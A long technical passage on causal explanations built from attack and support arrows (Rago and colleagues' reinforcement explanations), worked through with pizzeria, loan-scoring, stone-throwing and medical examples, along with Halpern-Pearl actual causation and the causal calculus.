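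The test also counts indirect effects, so if the source influences the target both directly and through a third variable, T(x) includes both routes. The arrow's label therefore depends on the total effect, even though its presence depends on a direct influence in the graph.

For a source that can only be 0 or 1, the three conditions reduce to switching the source to its other value and checking how the target changes. The influence is a support if the target moves in the same direction as the source, and an attack if it moves in the opposite direction. If the target does not change, there is no arrow.

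### The pizzeria

Rago and colleagues illustrate the method with a group of people who are deciding whether to enter a restaurant. The model has four variables, each 1 for true and 0 for false:

- U₁: the menu spells "margherita" correctly, and not like the cocktail;
- U₂: there is pineapple on the pizzas;
- V₁: the pizzeria seems to be genuinely Italian;
- V₂: the group goes in.

The equations are

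V₁ = U₁ ∧ ¬U₂

V₂ = V₁

where ¬ means "not". The influence graph therefore has three arrows, from U₁ to V₁, from U₂ to V₁ and from V₁ to V₂.

Start with a correct menu and no pineapple, so that the place seems Italian and the group goes in. Setting U₁ to 0 lowers V₁ to 0, so the spelling supports V₁. Setting U₂ to 1 also lowers V₁ to 0, so pineapple attacks it. Setting V₁ to 0 lowers V₂ to 0, which makes the last arrow a support. The same three experiments on the other inputs give these results:

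| U₁, U₂ | V₁, V₂ | U₁ to V₁ | U₂ to V₁ | V₁ to V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | support | attack | support |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | none | attack | support |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | support | none | support |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | none | none | support |

Pineapple attacks V₁ in both of the first two rows, although the pizzas in the first row have none. The arrow in the first row means that adding pineapple would deter the group, while the arrow in the second means that removing it would attract them. The arrows alone don't show which meaning applies, so a usable display should also print the variables' values.

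The spelling (U₁) has no arrow in the second row because a misspelling on the menu would change nothing when there is pineapple. The builder might therefore leave U₁ out. Leaving out V₁ would be a mistake in any row, since no arrow connects the menu or the pineapple directly to the group's decision.

In the last row, both things are wrong with the restaurant, and either is enough to keep V₁ at 0, so neither passes the test. Only the arrow from V₁ to V₂ remains. It shows that the group stays outside because the place does not seem Italian, but not why the place does not seem Italian. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not meant for cases where only several changes together have an effect.

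The 2021 paper introduces the pizzeria with a simpler mould that has a single test, for support. An influence passes if either of these holds:

- source and target are both 1, and setting the source to 0 makes the target 0;
- source and target are both 0, and setting the source to 1 makes the target 1.

When the menu is spelled correctly and the pizzas have no pineapple, the spelling supports V₁ and V₁ supports V₂, while pineapple has no arrow. (The paper's caption puts pineapple on the pizzas in this case, which must be a slip, since the group would then stay outside.) The explanation is then that the group goes in because the pizzeria seems Italian, given that the menu spells "margherita" correctly. This is true, but it omits that pineapple could have changed their minds.

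For variables with the values 0 and 1, the simple test and the reinforcement mould identify the same supports. The reinforcement mould also identifies the attacks, and it works for variables with more than two values, to which the simple test does not apply.

### The same influence under different moulds

Rago and colleagues remark that the *absence* of pineapple could also count as a support for V₁, given a slightly more complex mould. Under the reinforcement mould, the label on an arrow describes the direction of a variable's effect; for example, more pineapple makes the restaurant seem less Italian. If the label instead described the effect of the variable's current value, the lack of pineapple would be a support.

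Two of the kits in the 2020 paper follow this second notion. In the *monotonic* kit, a variable supports another if every alternative value of the first would make the current value of the second less probable, and attacks it if every alternative would make that value more probable. The looser *stochastic* kit compares the current probability with the average over the alternatives, weighted by their prior probabilities.

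The difference shows in the paper's example of a classifier that predicts rain from temperature and air pressure. Suppose the pressure is low, the temperature is medium, and the classifier predicts rain. At low pressure, the chance of rain calculated from the paper's probabilities is about 0.975 if the temperature is low or medium and above 0.999 if it is high. What role does temperature play here?

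- The monotonic kit gives no arrow, because a low temperature would leave the chance of rain exactly where it is.
- The stochastic kit gives an attack, because the average over low and high temperatures is above 0.975.
- The reinforcement mould, with the probability of rain as the target, gives a support, because a higher temperature raises the probability and a lower one does not.

None of these is an error. Warmer weather makes this classifier more confident of rain, and the present temperature makes it slightly less confident than an average alternative would. But someone who sees an arrow marked "attack" or "support" without knowing the mould could easily misjudge the effect of a change, so the diagram's legend should state the test in a sentence.

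The three also differ in how often they leave out a variable. The monotonic kit requires every alternative value to have an effect in the same direction, which becomes less likely as the number of values grows. The stochastic kit nearly always produces an attack or a support, but its guarantee is weaker, because a variable that supports the outcome on average may still have particular values that would support it more. The reinforcement mould allows values with no effect but, like the monotonic kit, leaves out a variable if any of its values works in the wrong direction.

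### The loan scorer's arrows, drawn twice

In the input–output model of the loan scorer, three influences run from job, income and missed payment to the output. The builder still has to decide whether the output is the approval probability or the lender's decision. The 2021 paper by Rago and colleagues is ambiguous on this point, because its output variable takes the class labels as values but it describes the variable's equation as computing probabilities. The probability fits better with their advice on using the explanations, which is about making a classification more or less probable.

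For the applicant with a job, a high income and no missed payment, the approval probability is 0.858. Three changes are enough to draw both versions:

| Change | New probability | Arrow to the probability | New decision | Arrow to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| job set to 0 | 0.450 | support | reject | support |
| income set to 0 | 0.690 | support | approve | none |
| missed payment set to 1 | 0.574 | attack | approve | none |

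When the output is the probability, the applicant's job and income both support approval, and a missed payment attacks it. When the output is the decision, only the job's support remains, because losing the job is the only single change that would turn the decision into a rejection.

Which version is more informative becomes clearer over all eight possible applicants. With the probability as output, every one of them gets the same three arrows. The logit is a sum of separate contributions and the probability rises with the logit, so a change in one feature always moves the probability in the direction of that feature's coefficient. The arrows are just the signs of the three coefficients, and they would be the same for any other applicant to this lender. Arrows to the decision differ from case to case:

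| Job, income, missed payment | Decision | Arrows to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | approve | job supports |
| 1, 1, 1 | approve | job and income support |
| 1, 0, 0 | approve | job supports, missed payment attacks |
| 1, 0, 1 | reject | income supports, missed payment attacks |
| 0, 1, 0 | reject | job supports |
| 0, 1, 1 | reject | job supports |
| 0, 0, 0 | reject | job supports |
| 0, 0, 1 | reject | none |

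The fourth applicant has a job, a low income and a missed payment. She can see that either a higher income or a clean payment record would get her the loan. The last applicant gets no arrows, because no single change would reverse the decision. The probability version is better for him because it shows which changes would bring him closer to approval.

A model with stronger interactions between its features would give different arrows for different inputs even if its output were a probability. The stairwell light is an extreme case. But for a simple additive scorer like this one, a reinforcement explanation of the probability adds little to a list of coefficients. Rago and colleagues (2023) apply the method to trained Bayesian and neural classifiers, whose equations are much harder to read.

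The decision version has its own weakness: it depends on the threshold. If the lender approved only above 0.6 instead of 0.5, a missed payment would bring the first applicant down to 0.574 and she would be refused the loan, so the missed payment would attack the decision too, even though the scorer's equation would be unchanged. Russo notes that a causal model drawn from a classifier abstracts from how the classifier works, and the decision is a coarser abstraction than the probability.

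Neither version shows how much a feature matters. The three changes lower the first applicant's probability by 0.408, 0.168 and 0.284, yet in the probability version the arrows from job and income look alike. The builder already has to compute these numbers to test the influences, so they could be printed beside the arrows without extra computation. Rago and colleagues suggest similar scores for their stochastic kit but leave them to future work.

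The builder must also state which class the output refers to. A rejected applicant may ask why they were rejected. If the output is the probability of rejection, every arrow changes its label, so job and income attack it and a missed payment supports it. Both diagrams are correct, but confusing them would reverse all the advice.

Changing the causal model also changes the arrows. In the real-world model, where income = job, the influence graph gains an arrow from job to income. For the applicant with no job, a low income and a missed payment, job now supports the decision, since getting a job lifts his probability to 0.574. His income still has no arrow to the decision, because setting it to 1 without the job gives only 0.154. This model therefore gives the rejected applicant a useful hint, while the other model's explanation for him is empty.

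### How many runs it takes

Suppose n features directly influence the output and each has k possible values. The builder needs one run for the original prediction and one more for each alternative value of each feature, which adds n(k − 1) runs, or three for the loan scorer. Trying every combination of changes to one or more features would take kⁿ − 1 additional runs, or seven for the loan scorer.

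The number of joint changes grows much faster than the number of one-at-a-time tests. With 20 features of five values each, there are 80 one-at-a-time tests and about 95 trillion joint changes. At a millisecond per run, the one-at-a-time tests take less than a tenth of a second, while trying every joint change takes about 3,000 years.

In a model with intermediate variables, a single run covers all the arrows that leave the same variable, since an intervention recomputes every target at once. Rago and colleagues leave the complexity of reinforcement explanations to future work, but the 2020 paper gives essentially this count for its monotonic and stochastic kits. For the 20-variable Bayesian network Child, it comes to fewer than 60 predictions, while LIME uses 5,000 by default. At 40 milliseconds per prediction, the speed of the slowest classifier in the paper's experiments, 60 predictions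 take 2.4 seconds and 5,000 take more than three minutes.

Most of this reduction in runs comes from ignoring combinations of features. The 2020 paper also has a *counterfactual* kit, which can give a variable an arrow if it contributes to a change together with others. This kit takes exponential time, and Rago and colleagues could not compute it for all their datasets. As a compromise, the builder could test pairs of features as well as single ones. For 20 features of five values, this adds 3,040 runs, which is still fewer than LIME uses, and it would find the two faults that keep people out of the pizzeria. But the reinforcement mould has no arrow for such a pair, so the builder would have to define another relation or report the pair separately.

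### Features with a continuous range

The number of runs is manageable only if each feature has few possible values. An income in whole euros between 0 and 200,000 needs 200,000 runs, and a continuous feature would need infinitely many. In practice a builder will test a sample of values, which weakens the arrows' guarantees.

The first two conditions of the mould must hold for every value of the source, so a sample can refute them with one counterexample but cannot prove them. The third condition requires only that some value move the target. One such value in the sample proves it, but failing to find one does not refute it. Sampling can therefore lead to wrongly accepting either of the first two conditions or wrongly rejecting the third.

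Testing only a few values can add an arrow that the full test would reject. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 and has an approval probability of 0.7. The builder tries incomes of 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 50,000, finds that the probability rises steadily, and draws a support arrow. But because of a quirk in the training data, the probability drops to 0.6 for incomes between 43,000 and 44,000. The first condition fails there, so income should have no arrow. If the applicant relies on the arrow and applies again with an income of 43,500, her approval probability will fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

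Sampling can also miss an arrow. If the probability is constant up to an income of 60,000 and jumps above it, the same four incomes show no effect, and the builder wrongly leaves income out.

Sampling can't mislabel a true attack as a support, because a sampled support requires at least one value at which the source and target moved in the same direction, and any such value rules out an attack. A sampled arrow therefore either has the right label or represents an influence that should have no arrow.

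The builder can avoid the problem for some classifiers. In a logistic regression like the loan scorer, the sign of a feature's coefficient shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output, and this holds for every value. A decision tree compares each feature with a finite number of cut-offs and its output is constant between them, so one test in each interval covers the whole range. A neural network usually has no such property, unless its designers have constrained its output to only rise or only fall as the feature increases.

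Where sampling is unavoidable, a fixed grid is better than random values because it makes the result repeatable. Rago and colleagues count repeatability as an advantage of their 2020 kits over LIME and SHAP. The kits involve no sampling, so the same input always gets the same explanation. With random values, a second run may hit the dip at 43,500 that the first one missed. A fixed grid can still give a wrong result, so the builder should publish the range and the step along with the arrow, for example "income supports approval, tested every 1,000 from 0 to 200,000".

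## What the attack and support arrows guarantee, and where they mislead

If the builder has tested every value of every variable, sampling can no longer produce a false arrow. A user can then safely conclude that the diagram has the properties that Rago and colleagues prove for every reinforcement explanation in their 2022 paper. The proofs are short because most of the properties follow almost directly from the definition.

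### The proved properties

Four of them hold for any causal model to which the reinforcement mould applies.

- *Uniqueness.* A given model, input and choice of variables to show yields exactly one reinforcement explanation, because each test has one answer for each influence. A user who asks twice gets the same diagram.
- *Acyclicity.* The arrows never form a loop, because each of them is also an arrow in the causal model, which has no loops. Nothing can attack or support itself, even indirectly, and a user who traces the arrows back from the output always reaches an end.
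- *Unambiguity.* No variable both attacks and supports another. The third condition of the mould rules this out, so the user never gets contradictory advice from one arrow.
- *Relevance.* An arrow joins two variables only if the equation of the second uses the first, because the builder tests nothing else. In the pizzeria, pineapple can't attack the decision to go in. It has to attack the impression that the place is Italian, so the user sees the intermediate step.

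Explanation methods that ignore the causal model can violate relevance. But an explanation derived from the model can repeat the model's errors, such as a causal arrow drawn in the wrong place.

The other three properties hold for binary models, in which every variable is 0 or 1.

*Bipolar counterfactuality* means that changing the source of an arrow always changes its target. This holds because the source has only one other value, and the third condition requires that some other value change the target. Users need this property if they want to use an arrow to decide what to change.

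*(Dis)agreement* means that a supporter has the same value as its target and an attacker has the opposite value. Suppose a supporter is 1. It can only change to 0, and that change must lower the target, so the target must have been 1. The other three cases work the same way.

*Coherence* concerns the variables with the value 1, which Rago and colleagues call the accepted arguments. A chain of supports with one attack at its beginning or end never leads from one accepted argument to another. Also, no argument receives a chain of supports from one accepted argument and a chain with such an attack from another. Both conditions follow from (dis)agreement, because the value stays the same along a support and flips along an attack. A chain with one attack that starts at 1 therefore ends at 0. The accepted arguments thus form a consistent position, much like an extension in Dung's theory.

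(Dis)agreement also makes the labels redundant in a binary model. Equal values mean support and different values mean attack, so anyone who knows the two values and knows that there is an arrow can work out its label. Only the presence or absence of an arrow adds information, and that depends on the *but-for test*, which checks whether changing one thing alone would have changed the outcome.

When a variable has more than two values, the label does indicate direction, but it guarantees less about whether the variable has an effect, because only one alternative value has to change the target. The definition also requires only a partial order, so some values may be neither higher nor lower than the current one. For example, a nursing diploma and a plumbing diploma might both rank above no diploma without either ranking above the other. For an applicant with the nursing diploma, the mould would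 then never test the plumbing diploma.

Besides reading single arrows in a diagram, users will combine changes, follow arrows from input to output, and take a missing arrow to mean that a variable doesn't matter. Rago and colleagues exclude only outcomes that need several changes at once, but other failures are easy to construct from the definition.

### Changing several things at once

When the misspelled menu and the pineapple are both present, neither has an arrow. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, because each factor would have been enough without the other. A missing arrow here means that changing that factor alone would not change the outcome, though the factor may still have played a part.

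A pollution case from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, makes the problem look worse. Company A dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. Applying the reinforcement mould to Halpern's numbers gives different arrows depending on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish:

| Lethal amount | From A to the deaths | From B to the deaths |
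|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | support | support |
| 80 kg | support | none |
| 50 kg | none | none |

The diagram has fewer arrows when the pollutant is more lethal. If 50 kg is enough to kill the fish, each company has dumped enough to kill them on its own, and the diagram connects neither company to the deaths. Halpern notes that if the threshold is 80 kg, the law would typically still call B a contributing cause.

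Two changes that each support an outcome can also cancel each other out. In the stairwell, the light is on when exactly one of the two switches is up. If both are down, raising either one turns the light on, so both switches support it. But raising both leaves the light off. Each arrow guarantees only the effect of one change with the rest of the input left alone, so advice based on two arrows should join them with "or", not "and".

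### Effects in both directions

Let D be the dose of a medicine, with the values 0, 1 and 2, and let the risk to the patient be

R = (D − 1)²

At a dose of 1 the risk is 0, and either raising or lowering the dose increases it to 1. The increase at the higher dose rules out an attack, and the increase at the lower dose rules out a support, so there is no arrow from dose to risk. The dose attacks the risk at 0 and supports it at 2. The arrow is missing only at the best dose, where the patient most needs to know that changing the dose would raise the risk.

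The range of values also affects the result. If D can be 3, which makes the risk 4, the arrow at a dose of 0 disappears as well, because a large enough increase in the dose then raises the risk above its current value of 1.

In a binary model, a missing arrow always means that changing the source alone has no effect on the target. In other models, it may instead mean that the effect has no single direction, and the diagram doesn't show which is the case. The builder could fix this by adding a third test to the mould, which may contain any number of tests. The new test would pick out influences that change the target but are neither attacks nor supports, using the results of runs already made.

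### Following a chain of arrows

Rago and colleagues point out that a user of the pizzeria diagram can see how to change the group's decision by changing whether the place seems Italian, which requires changing the spelling or the pineapple. This reasoning works for the pizzeria example, but not for every model.

Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, retells a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. Billy is ill in hospital. Monday's doctor gives him his medicine, so Tuesday's doctor does not. If Monday's doctor had failed to treat him, Tuesday's doctor would have done so. One dose is harmless, but two are lethal. Let X be "Monday's doctor skips the treatment", M "Tuesday's doctor treats Billy" and Y "Billy dies". The equations are

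M = X

Y = M ∧ ¬X

and in the actual case all three variables are 0. The mould gives these results:

- Setting X to 1 makes M 1, so X supports M.
- Setting M to 1 while X stays at 0 gives Billy two doses and makes Y 1, so M supports Y.
- Setting X to 1 also makes M 1. Billy then gets a single dose on Tuesday and Y stays at 0, so X has no arrow to Y.

The diagram shows a chain of two supports from a missed treatment on Monday to Billy's death. A user would naturally but wrongly conclude that missing Monday's treatment would have killed him. The influence from X to Y breaks this chain, but it is missing from the diagram, so the user can't see there that the conclusion is wrong.

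Halpern mentions a less contrived case with the same structure. Hot weather raises a person's body temperature, which triggers cooling that returns the temperature to normal. Nobody would say the hot weather caused the normal temperature.

In a binary model, a chain from X through M to Y is safe if every route from X to Y passes through M, as in the pizzeria example. Changing X then flips M, and since X affects Y in no other way, Y responds just as it would if someone had flipped M directly. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, gives the same condition for a related notion of cause.

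When variables can take more than two values, a chain of supports does not guarantee that the first variable affects the last, even if there is only one route between them. In another of Halpern's examples, which comes from Michael McDermott, a dog bites the right hand of a man who is about to set off a bomb. He presses the button with his left hand instead, and the bomb explodes. The press variable is 0 if he doesn't press the button, 1 if he uses his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. Without the bite, the press would have been 1 instead of 2, so the bite supports the press. Lowering the press to 1 changes nothing and lowering it to 0 prevents the explosion, so the press supports the explosion. But the bite made no difference to the explosion, because the man would otherwise have pressed the button with his right hand.

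Halpern proves that such a chain of but-for causes holds exactly when some change to X moves M to a value that, together with the changed X, gives Y a different value. The builder can check this without extra runs, because setting X to another value already recomputes both M and the output. A list beside the diagram could therefore show which inputs would change the output if changed alone.

### Direct and total effects

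The mould tests the total effect of an arrow's source on its target, so intermediate variables can change too. Rago and colleagues instead describe the arrow as showing what a change in the source does to the target "all else remaining the same". The changes in intermediate variables can switch the arrow's label between attack and support.

Suppose an unemployed woman is considering a training course that leads to a job. Let X be whether she takes the course, M whether she gets the job, and Y the resulting change in her finances, with

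M = X

Y = 2M − X

so that the job is worth 2 and the course costs 1. At present all three are 0. If she takes the course, she gets the job and Y rises to 1, so X supports Y. If M stays at 0, taking the course lowers Y to −1, which would make X an attacker.

Support is the right label for the arrow from the course to her finances when someone is deciding whether to take the course. But the diagram also has supports from the course to the job and from the job to her finances. If she didn't get the job, the course would only cost her money, yet the three supports together make it look as if the course would still help her.

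A complete reversal like this can't happen in a binary model, because the current values determine the label. But holding an intermediate variable fixed can still add or remove an arrow, and this is useful for working out what caused an event.

### Actual causes and the two stone-throwers

Lawyers use the but-for test to decide whether an act caused a harm. Its best-known failure is *preemption*, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is therefore not a cause, although her stone broke the bottle.

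Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of *actual cause* that gives the expected answer. In the modified version Halpern published in 2015, setting one or more variables X to the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold.

1. X has the values x in the actual case, and the outcome occurs.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not occur if X were set to x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value.
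3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If X is a single variable and W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. Every but-for cause is therefore an actual cause, and so is the source of every arrow in a reinforcement explanation. Halpern's definition allows only endogenous variables as causes, so a modeller has to give each input an endogenous copy. Not every actual cause is a but-for cause, as the stones example shows.

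Earlier versions of the definition also allowed variables in W to take values that they did not actually have. One could show that Suzy was a cause by imagining that Billy had not thrown. But the original version gave some odd results. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The original version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it lets us imagine that B shot and C did not. The modified version doesn't, because it holds the variables in W at their actual values.

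Halpern's model of the stones has variables for the two throws, for each stone hitting the intact bottle, and for the bottle shattering:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws ∧ ¬Suzy hits

shatters = Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits

where ∨ means "or". Both children throw, so Suzy hits, Billy does not, and the bottle shatters. The table compares the reinforcement arrows with those from a variant that holds the target's other parents at their actual values during each test.

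| Influence | Reinforcement mould | Other parents held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws → Suzy hits | support | support |
| Billy throws → Billy hits | none | none |
| Suzy hits → Billy hits | attack | attack |
| Suzy hits → shatters | none | support |
| Billy hits → shatters | none | none |

In the reinforcement explanation, nothing supports the bottle shattering. Setting "Suzy hits" to 0 changes "Billy hits" to 1, so the bottle shatters anyway. If "Billy hits" is held at its actual value of 0, the bottle survives, and "Suzy hits" then counts as a supporter. The same choice of W, the set of variables held at their actual values, makes Suzy's throw an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because Suzy's stone hits the bottle and no choice of W lets his throw make a difference.

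This result depends on including variables for the hits. With the single equation shatters = Suzy throws ∨ Billy throws, the two children play identical roles and neither gets an arrow in either column. *Causes and Explanations*, the paper in which Halpern and Pearl introduced their definition, also suggests a model without these variables, in which the bottle has the value 0 if it is intact, 1 if Suzy's stone shattered it and 2 if Billy's did. This model works for their definition but not for the reinforcement mould. Without Suzy's throw, the value would rise from 1 to 2, so her throw would *attack* the shattering only because Billy's hit has a higher number than hers.

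Always holding the other parents fixed gives the training course an attack arrow, which matches its direct effect. But it still draws the misleading chain in the story of the two doctors and leaves the two faults in the pizzeria without arrows. It can also give strange results. In another example that Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The man survives. With the poison held fixed, the antidote supports his survival, and it is an actual cause under all versions of the definition. But most people would hesitate to say that the antidote saved him, since without it there would have been no poison.

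No test that uses only the equations can avoid this conflict. Given that Billy throws, the stone equations reduce to Billy hits = ¬Suzy hits and shatters = Suzy hits ∨ Billy hits. The coffee story has the same equations with different names, no poison = ¬antidote and survives = antidote ∨ no poison. Halpern addresses this by adding information about what is normal. An assassin who poisons coffee that contains no antidote contradicts the story, so that possibility should not count.

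Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of cause is the right one. Researchers mostly test definitions on examples, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) rejects one definition for counting Billy's throw as a cause. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues instead from the ordinary meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination", and concludes that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate a principle that any such theory should satisfy. A builder's choice depends on the user's question. Explaining what would happen after a change requires the total effect, while explaining how the outcome came about requires holding the other parents fixed.

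The same device works with probabilities. Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Pouring*, use it to find out why a simulated robot spilled what it was pouring. For a parameter such as the size of the target container, they hold at their actual values the variables that are not on the path from that parameter to the spill. They then compute the probability of a spill for each alternative value and, among the values where it falls below a threshold, choose the one closest to the current value. Because the result is a value and not a direction, the method would also work for a dose that can be too high or too low.

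### From argumentation frameworks back to equations

Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, work in the opposite direction, turning an attack-only argumentation framework into equations, one for each argument. Each equation computes the argument's label (in, out or undecided) from the labels of its attackers. An intervention replaces an argument's equation with a fixed label.

Their first theorem is that, without interventions, the solutions of these equations are exactly the framework's complete labellings, so the translation preserves the framework's meaning. The proof checks that each of the three labels has the same condition in the equations as in a complete labelling.

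Translating argumentation frameworks into structural equations predates Liu and colleagues' work. *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023) cites an earlier translation of loop-free frameworks, but uses a method without counterfactuals, partly because counterfactuals take so much computation. Liu and colleagues also allow frameworks with loops, so their equations can have several solutions.

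Earlier counterfactual methods for argumentation change one argument and let all the others adjust. To reject an argument, they add a new attacker; to accept it, they delete the attacks on it. This is the but-for test again, and preemption defeats it in the same way. Liu and colleagues show this with a framework whose arguments are only letters, but the story of the stones fits it:

- "Suzy's stone hits" attacks "the bottle stays whole" and "Billy's stone hits".
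- "Billy throws" attacks "Billy holds back", which attacks "Billy's stone hits".
- "Billy's stone hits" attacks "the bottle stays whole".
- "The bottle stays whole" attacks "the bottle shatters".

Nothing attacks "Suzy's stone hits" or "Billy throws", so both are labelled in, as is "the bottle shatters". If Suzy's hit is switched to out, Billy's hit becomes in and the bottle still shatters. But if Suzy's hit is out and Billy's hit is held at its actual label, which is also out, then "the bottle stays whole" is in and "the bottle shatters" is out. Suzy's hit is therefore an actual cause of the shattering, and Billy's throw is not.

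The example of overdetermination is a framework in which two arguments each attack the only attacker of a third. Rejecting only one of the two leaves the third accepted, but rejecting both does not, so the two are a joint cause of its acceptance.

Liu and colleagues compare these results with those of four earlier methods. *Root reasons* are the accepted arguments at the start of the chains of defence that lead to the outcome. A *sufficient* set defends itself and the outcome. A *necessary* argument belongs to every admissible set that contains the outcome. The last method looks for the most similar labelling of the same framework in which the outcome has a different label.

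| Method | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|
| Root reasons | Suzy | both defenders |
| Sufficient sets | one of them includes both Suzy and Billy | either defender |
| Necessary arguments | Suzy | no defender |
| Most similar labelling | nothing | nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | Suzy | both defenders, jointly |

The last of the earlier methods finds nothing because each of these frameworks has only one complete labelling. The complaint against root reasons is less clear, since for overdetermination they consist of the same two arguments that Liu and colleagues identify. The two methods differ in a framework where the outcome has two attackers and each defender defeats one of them. The root reasons are again both defenders, but the new method counts each defender as a cause by itself, because losing either one would defeat the outcome. The new method can therefore distinguish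 cases where either defender would have been enough from cases where both were needed.

Liu and colleagues claim that their method is more expressive and reliable than the earlier ones. They support this well for preemption and overdetermination, but those are the two structures they designed the method to handle. Sufficient sets are also used to answer a different question, so including more is not a failure.

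Loops are another weak point because they can allow more than one solution. Suppose two arguments, a and c, attack each other, b also attacks c, and c attacks the outcome. All but c are accepted. If b is rejected instead, there are several solutions, and the outcome remains accepted in only one of them. Liu and colleagues count b as a cause because *some* solution changes the outcome. If they required *every* solution to change it, b would not be a cause by itself, but a and b together would be. They leave this stricter definition, and the question of how much computation their method needs, to future work.

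Their method can't repair a finished reinforcement explanation because it doesn't cover support. Even with equations for support, it couldn't help in the stones example, because the shattered bottle has no incoming arrows. The builder has to hold variables fixed earlier, when testing the influences in the causal model.

### What a mould for joint changes would cost

Holding all of a target's other parents fixed needs no extra runs, because it replaces one intervention with another. The full definition of actual cause takes more computation because it allows any set W of variables to be held fixed. Ten candidate variables give 1,024 such sets, and thirty give about a billion. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is an actual cause is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed W and alternative value, but no known method finds them quickly in every model.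 Joint causes are harder still, because one must also show that no smaller set would do. Even so, the modified definition is easier to compute than the two earlier versions.

Testing joint changes adds its own cost. For the earlier example of 20 features with five values each, the numbers of additional runs are:

| Features changed together | Runs | Time at 1 ms per run | Time at 40 ms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
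| 2 | 3,040 | 3 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 72,960 | 73 seconds | 49 minutes |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 21 minutes | 14 hours |

Yes-or-no features have far fewer combinations to test. Testing every combination of 20 such features takes about a million runs, or about 17 minutes at a millisecond each.

Joint causes are also hard to show in a diagram. Each needs an arrow from a *set* of arguments, which a mould can't produce, and there may be a great many such sets. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the result changes when any eight of her voters switch to her opponent. There are 24,310 ways to choose those eight, and under the modified definition each choice is a separate joint cause. The phrase "any eight of the seventeen" would be far more useful than an arrow for each choice.

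The builder can avoid arrows from sets by adding variables to the causal model, as Halpern does for a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match both start. In the pizzeria, the added variables would be "only the spelling is wrong", "only the pineapple is wrong" and "both are wrong". With a misspelled menu and pineapple, "both are wrong" is 1 and attacks the impression that the place is Italian. Pineapple supports "both are wrong", and correct spelling attacks it, so the ordinary reinforcement mould connects both inputs to the outcome. But n possible faults can require up to 2ⁿ − 1 added variables. The chains are also of the unsafe kind, because removing the pineapple would only move the restaurant from "both are wrong" to "only the spelling is wrong".

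The builder can save model runs by testing joint changes only when no single change would alter the output. It then tries pairs of inputs, then triples, and stops at the first size that works or when time runs out. Any set found this way is minimal, because the builder has already ruled out all the smaller ones. For the applicant with no job, a low income and a missed payment, whose decision had no arrows in the input–output model, this takes three more runs. Getting a job and clearing the missed payment would raise his approval probability to 0.690, and getting a job with a high income would raise it to 0.574, so either pair of changes would get him the loan.

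## When the framework must support reasoning: causal rules and assumptions

In a reinforcement explanation, the causal model computes every value, and the arrows only show how the values depend on one another. This is enough for a loan applicant who agrees with the facts on her form and wants to know how they affected her score. But she may dispute one of those facts, for example if the lender recorded a missed payment and her bank statement shows that the money left her account on time. A value may also be missing, which leaves no complete input on which to test the influences. Or she may ask what would have happened if one fact had been different, when some of the others are unknown.

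For such cases, researchers make each argument a derivation instead of a variable. A derivation starts from assumptions or observations, applies causal rules and reaches a conclusion. It attacks another derivation if its conclusion contradicts something that the other relies on. For example, the applicant can use the bank statement to make an argument that attacks every argument with the missed payment among its premises. Dung's theory then determines which arguments can be accepted together, so the framework itself produces the answer.

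### Causal rules

A causal rule a ⇒ A means that the propositions in the set a together cause the proposition A. In *Causation and Argumentation*, Bochman, Cerutti and Rienstra (2025) survey a theory of such rules called the causal calculus, and they note that Pearl's structural equations are an instance of it. A set v of propositions is a *causal model* of a list of rules Δ if

v = Δ(v)

where Δ(v) contains everything that the rules directly cause when all the members of v hold. Whatever v causes must therefore be in v, and whatever is in v must have a cause in v. The second requirement is Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason. Ordinary logic has nothing like it, because there every proposition follows from itself.

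An example that goes back to Pearl has three rules:

rain ⇒ wet grass

sprinkler ⇒ wet grass

rain ⇒ wet street

As they stand, their only causal model is the empty set, because nothing causes the rain or the sprinkler. The modeller can add the rules rain ⇒ rain and sprinkler ⇒ sprinkler, which allow each of the two to hold without any further cause. Propositions with such a rule are called *assumptions*. An *axiom*, written ∅ ⇒ A, is stronger because it has to hold in every model. With the two assumptions there are four models:

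- nothing holds;
- rain, wet grass and wet street;
- sprinkler and wet grass;
- all four propositions.

Someone who sees a wet street can now reason from effect to cause. Both models with a wet street contain rain, so it must have rained. If they know only that the grass is wet, they can't tell whether rain or the sprinkler caused it. If they also know that the street is dry, the sprinkler must have caused it.

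The models contain less information than the rules. A theory with the single rule A ⇒ B and a theory with the single rule A ⇒ C both have only the empty model. If A becomes an assumption, the first theory gains the model {A, B} and the second gains {A, C}. An explanation therefore has to include the rules it relies on, because a list of possible situations doesn't show what causes what.

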